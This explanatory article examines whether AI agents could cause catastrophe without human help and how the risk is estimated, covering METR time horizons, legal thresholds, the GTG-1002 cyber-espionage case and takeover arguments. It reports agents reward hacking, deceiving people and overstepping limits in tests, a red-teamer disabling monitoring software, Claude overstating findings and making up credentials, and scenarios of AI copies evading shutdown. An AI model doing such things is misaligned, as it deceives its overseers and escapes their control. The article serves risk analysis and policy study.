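# Whether AI could cause a catastrophe without human help, and how such risks are judged

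## AI agents and probabilities: the background

Autonomous harm is harm that an AI system causes without significant human help. People who study it ask whether it could lead to a catastrophe, or even human extinction, and how anyone can estimate the probability. Writers differ over how much human help counts as significant and how many deaths make a catastrophe. Forecasting studies often define a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

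The question of whether AI could cause a catastrophe without human help has to be considered together with how such risks are judged, because no such catastrophe has ever happened. There are no past cases to count, as an insurer counts house fires to estimate the chance of another. All the available evidence concerns parts of a catastrophe: a test in which a model finished a long programming task, an incident in which a model got round a restriction, a study of how closely a company watches its own systems. Estimates of the overall risk based on this evidence differ by factors of ten to a million. People disagree partly about AI and partly about how to reason with small probabilities, and it is hard to separate these disagreements without some understanding of both subjects.

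Governments face the same difficulty when deciding when to act on AI risks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government that acts early may therefore lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

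### AI agents and capability tests

A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps by itself. An ordinary program, which developers call a scaffold, connects the model to the tools. It gives the model the task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser, then executes the command that the model writes and returns the result. It repeats this until the model signals that the task is finished or the budget runs out. An agent can write code, run it, read the error message, change a line and run it again, whereas a person has to run the code that a chatbot writes. Autonomous harm is mostly a question about agents because a model that only answers questions needs a person to act on the answers.

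Capability means what a system can do when it tries, and researchers measure it by giving systems tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure used by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Each task has a clear criterion of success, and the agent works on it in an environment, a computer set up for the purpose, with limits on time and on how much text it may process. METR staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set, for about a thousand runs in all. The success rate is the share of runs that meet the criterion. Before relying on this rate, METR uses software and human reviewers to search the runs for "reward hacks", in which the agent passed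 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

The practice stage matters a good deal for judging risk because a clumsy scaffold or too small a budget can make a model fail. A failure therefore shows only that the model failed with that set-up and that much effort. A genuine success is firmer evidence, since it shows that at least one set-up works. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation". (Forecasters use the same word to mean the procedure for asking a person for a probability.)

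A low test score doesn't show whether a system was unable to do the task or did not try. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Suppose a family keeps a dog in a fenced garden and wants to know whether it will get out. Capability is whether the dog can get over the fence when it tries. Propensity is how often it tries unprompted. Opportunity is the state of the fence and gate, and whether anyone is watching.

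Knowing one of these does not settle the others. A dog that clears a higher bar at an agility show has the capability, but it jumped on command and may behave quite differently at home. A dog that has stayed in the garden for a year may be placid, or it may have tried to jump the fence every night and failed. A dog that sleeps all day will stay in the garden even if the gate is open.

The same confusions arise easily with AI systems. A capability test instructs the agent to do the thing in question, so a success rate of 60% does not measure propensity, which is how often a system does something when nobody asked it to. A clean record in ordinary use is weak evidence about capability, because ordinary users rarely ask for anything dangerous. Opportunity means the access, permissions and weak defences that let an action succeed, and it varies between deployments even when the model stays the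 same. Capability, propensity and opportunity are not independent. A more capable agent finds more weak spots in the same defences, so anyone who multiplies their probabilities has to make each one conditional on the others.

METR organised its first Frontier Risk Report around this division. The report assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in early 2026, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results. Where progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. As for opportunity,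 a METR researcher playing a misbehaving model inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning, would have caught the attempt almost at once.

From this evidence, METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down. This assessment was less alarming than the capability results alone would have supported, but more alarming than the lack of power-seeking in the record would have suggested.

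### The time horizon

The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR researchers proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

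$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a human time $t$, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the value of $t$ at which $p(t)$ equals one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because METR wants tasks that cannot be split into independent pieces.

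METR's values have grown fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

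That warning follows from the method, because METR needs tasks that the model fails to locate the point where success falls to one half, and it was running out of them. Lee notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours. Most of the human times for long tasks were also estimates. When METR (2026) announced the suite in January, only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times.

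On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news outlet The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper had put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. The best current estimate of task length is therefore about 40 hours of human work, but it is second-hand, and the 16-hour figure from May remains the safer lower bound.

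The meaning of a working week on this scale is disputed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar. The fitted curve shows roughly how much the bar matters. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success as 4 hours. If its 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the formula gives $\beta = 1$, and extrapolating the same curve gives 99% success only for tasks of up to about ten minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

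Whether a 50% success rate is low for causing harm depends on the consequences of failure. At those odds, someone who can try ten times without penalty has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once, while someone whose plan needs ten such steps to work in a row, with no second chances, has a 0.1% chance. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, but METR's data suggest that they often are not. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help with the mixed tasks but do little for the ones that always fail.

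Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites differences listed in the original paper: a computer scores every task, no task involves other agents who cooperate or compete, and few tasks penalise mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource. He also thinks the sample of people who set the human times is too small and too biased. The November update partly addressed such criticism by adding tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

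Company data also give shorter horizons than the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. The length of task at which the agents succeed half the time is therefore near the two-to-four-hour band, or around a tenth of a working week. Naam calculates that the horizon at 80% success is about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upward. He calculates that the values people extrapolate from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively.

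Some of this gap comes from which people the AI is compared with. METR times people who are new to the code, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster, according to estimates Naam cites. If OpenAI's estimates assume that its own researchers do the tasks, that could explain most of the difference at 50%. It would not explain a factor of 33 or 41 at 80%, so Naam's point about reliability mostly stands.

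The benchmark probably overstates how well an agent could carry out a long harmful operation on its own, because people would be trying to stop it and errors would have serious consequences. The benchmark is a better guide to the parts of such an operation that give quick, clear feedback. METR's risk report lists finding software vulnerabilities as one example of work that is easy to verify and that agents do well.

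### Subjective probability and orders of magnitude

Roughly 40,000 of the 340 million people in the United States die on the roads each year, or about 1 in 8,500. This probability is a frequency, calculated by dividing the number of deaths by the population. A person who gives a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century can't calculate a frequency this way, because there is only one such century. The 5% is a subjective probability, a degree of belief expressed as a number. One way to interpret it is that the person should make choices as if extinction were about as likely as drawing a red ball, blindfolded, from an urn with 5 red balls and 95 white ones.

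Subjective probabilities have to be consistent with each other. For example, someone who counts extinction as a catastrophe should not give extinction a higher chance than catastrophe. Observers can also check a person's record over many questions. When a good weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days.

The check fails for a single improbable event. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe this century a probability of 1%, another gives it 0.01%, and none occurs. The first had given that outcome a probability of 99% and the second 99.99%, so it favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.01, although their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of 100.

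An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. From 1% down to 1 in 10,000 is two orders of magnitude, and from there to 1 in 10 million is three more. Numbers this small are hard to grasp, so it helps to compare them with runs of heads from a fair coin and with ordinary risks. The risks in the table are rough annual values for one person in the United States.

| Probability | Heads in a row | A risk of about this size |
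|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 to 7 | Death from any cause, for a man in his late fifties |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 13 | Death in a road accident |
| 1 in 10 million | about 23 | Death by lightning |

The risks in the table are annual, while estimates about AI often cover decades or a century, so the two can't be compared directly. A 1% chance over a hundred years, spread evenly, is about 1 in 10,000 per year, so two people who quote those two numbers may agree about the risk.

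The other caution is that two risks can be equal for each person but differ in whether people die separately or all at once. Road deaths are largely independent of each other, and the yearly total is steady enough for governments to plan around it. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that everyone dies poses about the same risk to each person as the roads do, but in nearly every year it would kill no one.

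## What counts as severe harm without human help

An estimate of the risk of autonomous harm means little unless its author defines how much human help is allowed and how much harm is required. Legislators, AI companies and forecasters set both limits to suit their own purposes, and their thresholds for severe harm range from 50 deaths to the deaths of nearly everyone on Earth.

### Four kinds of human help

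People can help an AI system cause harm by choosing the goal, directing the steps, doing physical work or running the infrastructure the AI depends on. For example, in a fraud that empties a company's bank account, someone decides to steal the money. Someone chooses which employee to approach, what to write, and what to try if the employee gets suspicious. Someone may also have to take a document to a counter in person. Engineers who know nothing about the fraud keep the data centre, the telephone network and the bank's computers running.

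An AI system could take over any one of these roles while people kept the rest, so "without human help" is ambiguous unless the speaker names the missing help. The risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI laws, illustrate this. A model can reach the top tier for cyberattacks by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention". It can also reach that tier by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack "given only a high-level desired goal", in which case a person still chooses the goal and the model directs the steps. The top tier for biological threats includes a model that can complete the whole cycle of work by itself once someone has connected it to tools and equipment. People still have to build and install the machines that do the physical work.

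The time horizon is relevant to only one of these kinds of help. METR's staff set the agent's goal, the tasks need no physical work, and other people maintain the computers it runs on. A longer horizon shows that agents can direct their own steps for longer, but it is not evidence that they would choose a harmful goal or could keep running without people to supply their electricity.

### Who intended the harm

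Cases differ both in the kind of human help involved and in whether anyone wanted the harm. In AI-assisted misuse, a person wants to do harm, directs the operation and uses AI for part of the work. In delegated misuse, a person gives the order and the AI carries it out alone. In unintended harm, nobody wanted the result.

Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from the wide adoption of AI. Because this scheme sorts risks by intention rather than autonomy, it puts both kinds of misuse under one heading. It is useful for assigning blame, but it doesn't show how much the AI did alone.

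Bengio and colleagues describe two ordinary ways an AI system can acquire a goal its developers never wanted, which could lead to unintended harm. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. Second, a model may draw the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither system did any damage. The examples show how a system can acquire an unintended goal, but not whether that goal would be dangerous.

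Whether a person ordered the harm also affects which evidence matters. To cause unintended harm, a system needs both the capability and the propensity. In delegated misuse, the motive comes from the person giving the order, so a test in which the model never misbehaves unprompted offers little reassurance. The main safeguard within the model is its training to refuse such orders.

Loss of control over an AI system can begin as misuse. Bengio and colleagues consider a person who deliberately builds or instructs an AI system to escape human control, whether from malice, emotional attachment to AI, or a belief that people should have less control over it. If the system succeeded, that person could no longer stop it. The researchers consider it very uncertain how common such motives are, and treat a system that acts against its developers' intentions by itself as the more common concern.

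### Hard cases

Classifying real events requires a rule for when human help is significant. The share of the work that people did is a misleading measure, as the best-documented case shows.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of intrusions. It estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort.

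People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting a network to breaking into it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and what data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes working.

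Those minutes mattered more than their share of the work suggests, because the operators had set up the campaign to wait for their approval at these points. Nobody knows whether they could sometimes have succeeded without these checks. But Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made up data, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

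The estimate that the AI did 80–90% of the work is Anthropic's own. The pace of the campaign supports the view that the AI did most of the work, since no person could type several operations per second. But Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so the AI's true share would be lower if the group did any planning elsewhere.

A more useful rule is that, once somebody or something has set the goal, human help is significant if the harm depends on it and the person giving it knows what it is for. The approvals in GTG-1002 meet both conditions, so the campaign counts as AI-assisted misuse, though it is close to delegated misuse. Anthropic's description of an attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale" is a fair account of who did the work, but would be wrong as an account of who was in control.

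A self-spreading computer worm seems harder to classify. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. It reached thousands of machines, and a design mistake made it copy itself so often that many became unusable. Nobody steered it after its release, and by Morris's account he had not meant to do damage. But he had written every step in advance, so he had given all his help before the harm began. The lack of a human operator while a program runs is therefore poor evidence of autonomy. A worm that used an AI model to work out new steps for each machine would be different, because its author would only have set the goal and launched it. It would count as delegated misuse if the author wanted the damage and as unintended harm if not.

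Harm caused by an AI system still counts as autonomous when it depends on unwitting helpers, who do work for the system without knowing what the work is for. Examples are a courier the system pays to deliver a parcel and a technician it tricks into changing a setting. An accomplice who knows the purpose and helps anyway is giving significant human help, even if the AI system thought of the plan.

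In the GTG-1002 case, the unwitting helper was an AI. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. The deception worked until the sustained activity triggered detection. An AI system that relied on unwitting people would face a similar risk of detection, which would grow with the number of people, so its plan could be autonomous by the rule above and still be fragile. If each of 100 helpers had an independent 2% chance of becoming suspicious and raising the alarm, the chance that none of them did would be about 13%.

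The work of the engineers who run power stations does not count as significant help, because they do not know what the AI is doing with the electricity. Every AI system needs power, so if their work did count, no AI could cause autonomous harm until machines ran the grid, and the term "autonomous harm" would be useless.

Dependence on infrastructure that people maintain still limits what an AI system could do, and it matters more the longer the harm takes. An hour-long attack needs electricity only for that hour, but a system that killed most of the people who maintain the grid would lose power unless it could replace them. This is why RAND, an American research institute, includes the ability to operate without human maintainers among the requirements for extinction by AI. The owners of infrastructure can also intervene. GTG-1002 relied on access to Claude through Anthropic accounts, which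 the company banned as it identified them over ten days.

### The wording of the laws

California and New York have both written a version of "without human help" into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The act covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and mostly requires their developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

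Its central term is "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
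- engaged in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack or that, in a person, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and a later amendment aligned it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended act has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, including the phrase about meaningful oversight (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

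"Oversight", "intervention" and "supervision" all refer to people watching or steering the conduct. The phrase does not depend on who chose the goal, did the physical work or ran the computers. If someone orders an AI agent to commit a large theft and goes to bed, then on a natural reading the agent acts without meaningful supervision, even though a person wanted the theft. The clause therefore covers delegated misuse as well as unintended harm, which makes it broader than many discussions of "rogue AI". AI-assisted misuse appears mainly in the clause on weapons.

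An operation like GTG-1002 that did $2 billion of damage might fall outside both acts' definitions. It would involve none of the listed weapons. People would have approved the main steps, so its conduct might not count as unsupervised, and the model would have obeyed its users instead of evading them. A court could still bring the operation within the definitions by deciding that a few minutes of approval are not "meaningful" supervision of several hours of work, but neither act defines "meaningful".

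Both acts also exclude some harms, however large. They do not count risks from lawful activity of the federal government, such as lawful military use of AI, or from information that a model gives out if the public could already get it elsewhere in much the same form.

### How much harm is severe

The legal threshold of 50 people is a policy choice. California's legislators changed it from more than 100 people in an earlier draft, according to a California State Assembly analysis of that draft. The laws also define a less severe category, the "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. One injury is enough if a loss of control over the model caused it. An incident can also qualify without any injury if the model deceived its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and thereby clearly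 raised the catastrophic risk.

OpenAI uses two thresholds. For legal purposes, its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Its internal policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI chose this higher threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and its safeguards also address smaller harms.

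That definition comes from the version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI introduced in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). When OpenAI (2026) published its legal framework in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework, so the threshold may change.

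Forecasting studies usually set their threshold for a catastrophe far above either figure, at 10% of humanity, which is now roughly 800 million people. The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive.

Existential catastrophe is a different kind of threshold because it concerns what humanity permanently loses. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into use for outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His definition includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a world permanently locked into a terrible form. *STAMP/STPA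 Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists similar outcomes from the literature on AI: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and the lasting disempowerment of humanity.

Disempowerment could leave billions of people alive, healthy and even comfortable, but permanently unable to change how AI systems run the world. By Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, this could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. That would depend on how much of humanity's potential was lost along with its control, which is partly a judgement about what makes a future good.

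| Term | Deaths | Other ways to qualify | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | One death or injury from loss of control | Deception that defeats monitoring and raises catastrophic risk | SB 53, RAISE Act |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage | SB 53, RAISE Act |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Preparedness Framework |
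| Catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity in five years | None | Forecasting studies |
| Extinction | All but a few thousand people | None | The 2022 tournament |
| Existential catastrophe | Anywhere from none to everyone | Permanent loss of humanity's potential | Bostrom, Ord |

Evidence that AI could cause one level of harm is not evidence that it could cause the next. An accident at one large factory could kill more than 50 people. The smallest catastrophe, which would kill 800 million, would have to spread across continents despite governments' efforts to stop it. To cause extinction, the harm would also have to reach isolated communities and keep killing after every survivor knew of the danger. Extinction would kill only about ten times as many people as the smallest catastrophe, but it would leave fewer than 5,000 survivors rather than some 7.4 billion, a difference of a factor of about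 1.5 million.

Forecasters treat catastrophe and extinction as separate events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises a 2022 tournament in which the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster, a person with a proven record on short-range questions, gave 9% and 1%. Dividing these medians roughly suggests that experts thought about three in ten catastrophes would end in extinction, and superforecasters about one in nine.

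A disaster can also do great financial damage without causing many deaths. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a self-spreading program that Russian military hackers released in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage, ten times the figure in the American laws, yet it caused no confirmed deaths. Showing that an AI agent could do as much damage would show that it could cause a catastrophe in the legal sense, but would hardly help answer the forecasters' question, which is about deaths.

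Even a good argument that AI could not kill everyone leaves open whether it could kill thousands, so ruling out extinction does not answer a warning about severe harm.

A worse outcome is usually no more probable than a milder one, but existential catastrophe can be an exception because permanent disempowerment need not involve any deaths. Someone who thinks AI is more likely to take control peacefully than to kill can consistently consider an existential catastrophe more probable than a catastrophe.

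### Active and passive loss of control

People could be disempowered whether or not AI systems act against them. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. In what they call active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding their actions, disabling monitoring or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people adopt AI so widely, and rely on it so heavily for decisions and other important functions, that they stop being in charge.

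The definition includes cases where people could regain control, but only with great sacrifice, so a loss of control need not be an existential catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues report that some writers consider the loss a harm in itself, whatever follows, but that the more common view is that it is a dangerous state that may lead to harm. Barrett and colleagues also treat speed and intention as separate matters. People might lose control in an instant or over years, and they might give it up deliberately or by accident.

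Passive loss of control is hard to classify as harm without human help, because people may be helping at every stage. They could go on building data centres, repairing power lines and signing off decisions, but they would no longer choose the goals or direct the steps. An official might approve 500 AI recommendations a day without reading them. An organisation chart would show a human in charge, but it is hard to call that oversight "meaningful" when the official does not know what the approvals are for. Barrett and colleagues also point out that hazards can arise even when every AI operates exactly as its developers trained it to.

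Active and passive loss of control also require different evidence. Tests of deception, hacking and long tasks help assess the active form, which is the focus of Bengio and colleagues' assessment. The passive form requires evidence about people's behavior, such as how often they accept a machine's wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of such over-reliance in work done with generative AI. They consider it highly speculative that effects on individuals could add up to a wider breakdown of society's institutions, and researchers do not yet have methods to measure whether that is happening.

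## The general argument that AI could do it alone, and the general objections

Few people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe by itself doubt every part of the argument. Most accept some of its premises and reject one or two. Written out in full, the premises are:

1. An AI system can pursue a long plan and adjust it when a step fails.
2. It can keep running outside its operator's control.
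3. It has some route to harm on a large scale.
4. Defenders fail to stop it.
5. It can do without people afterwards.
6. It would in fact act this way.

The argument that AI could cause a smaller disaster alone requires fewer assumptions. An agent that ran a chemical plant's safety controls might kill more than 50 people in an hour. It would not need a long plan, and the harm would be over before the operator tried to regain control. It also would not have to keep running without people afterwards, as a system that killed everyone would.

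| Premise | More than 50 deaths | Catastrophe | Extinction | Permanent takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues a long plan | Not always | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps running outside control | Not always | Usually | Almost always | Yes |
| Has a route to harm | Yes, at one site | Yes, across continents | Yes, reaching every refuge | Yes, a route to power |
| Defenders fail | For hours | For weeks or months | For good | For good |
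| Does without people | No | No | Almost always | Yes, or it can force them to work |
| Would act this way | Yes, unless a person orders it | Yes, unless a person orders it | Yes, unless a person orders it | Yes, unless a person orders it |

The main exception under extinction is harm that spreads by itself, such as an epidemic, which could continue after the AI system stopped. The table also leaves out passive loss of control, where defenders have no attack to stop.

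Each outcome can be no more probable than the least probable premise it needs, and a later section explains how to combine the probabilities.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assumes the last premise in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He supposes that people, for some odd reason, keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and asks whether those systems could win, by which he means being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

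Earlier writers, notably Bostrom, imagined an AI system vastly better than people at research, hacking and persuasion. Karnofsky thinks that a system about as able as a skilled person working remotely from a computer would be enough, because there could be so many copies of it. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so the computers that trained the first such system could run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes $10^{30}$ operations for training and $10^{14}$ operations per second to run one copy. A year has about $3.2 \times 10^{7}$ seconds, so the number of copies that could run for a year is

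$$N = \frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.2 \times 10^{7}} \approx 3 \times 10^{8}$$

That is about 300 million copies, more than 100 times the number of personnel in the US armed forces and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer.

Karnofsky adapted these figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, assuming that such a system arrives around 2036. The result is sensitive to them. For example, the report's central estimate of the running cost is ten times his, and changing only that number cuts the population to about 30 million. Karnofsky notes that using all of the report's central estimates would give more copies than his figure, but at a later date.

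A more serious weakness is that copies of one model are less useful than the same number of different people, because the copies all have the same gaps. In METR's tests, GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt, and a million more copies would not have helped with those.

Karnofsky expects the AI systems to look for somewhere safe from shutdown, because people could try to switch their computers off. They might recruit human allies to rent servers, or seem to do a company's work while using its computers for their own ends. Under the rule in the previous section, allies who know what they are helping with count as significant human help, so these scenarios are autonomous harm only if the companies are deceived and any helpers are unwitting. He also doesn't think running only a few AI systems would be safe, because a single one that found enough security holes could start copying itself onto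 other computers.

Another common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power doesn't help if the AI systems work together against people. But he assumed at the start that they would. If rival companies' systems had unrelated goals, or if some of them kept serving their users, the 300 million copies would not all work together.

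### Predicting the winner without the moves

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, and so end up with systems whose goals nobody chose. They expect that a system much more capable than people would pursue such goals at humanity's expense, and that people would be unable to stop it.

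Yudkowsky and Soares do not think they need to know how an AI would win to expect that it would. Someone who plays chess against Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human player, can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing.

In chess, this reasoning is sound, and the rating system puts a number on it. The stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

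$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where $D$ is the difference between the two players' ratings. The best programs are very roughly 800 points above the best people, which gives an expected score of 0.99. Nobody has to know a single move to calculate this.

But $D$ comes from the results of thousands of games, and there is no such record for AI against humanity. Much of the disagreement is about how big the gap would be and whether one number could describe it. Starting from the assumption that AI is far better at everything that matters assumes most of the conclusion.

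Chess players also start with equal pieces. Stockfish could not win with only a king, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. Humanity would start with the armies, the power stations and the off switches, so an AI system would first need to acquire resources of its own. Karnofsky's argument is more useful here than the chess analogy because it is about how AI systems might do that.

Chess also differs from a takeover of the world in how much practice is possible. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, and its losses did no harm. An AI system could practise breaking into simulated computers in much the same way, so the chess analogy fits hacking better than the whole plan. The system could not rehearse a takeover, and a failed attempt would warn the defenders.

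Still, the fact that nobody can describe the attack doesn't show that AI is safe. Defenders usually block the routes they have thought of, so a successful attack is likely to use one they haven't. It is reasonable to argue, without naming a route, that a system could cause a catastrophe alone if it is far ahead of people in most of the relevant skills and has time to gather resources. That argument is weak for the systems of 2026, whose skills are uneven, so their routes have to be examined individually.

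It also leaves largely open how bad the defeat would be. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), Mikołaj Sienicki, of the Polish-Japanese Academy of Information Technology in Warsaw, and Krzysztof Sienicki separate four stages of a disaster: its start, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any chance to recover. They require evidence for each. The paper is a preprint that may not have been peer reviewed, and it gives no probability of extinction. Even so, brilliant play at one task is not evidence for every later stage of a disaster.

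### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing, but they don't think this has to lead to a loss of control. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they are not predicting that AI will have only small effects.

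Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence is a poor guide to it. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better tools and knowledge. AI is one of those tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare an AI system with people who also use AI, and see no useful sense in which the system would be more intelligent than those people.

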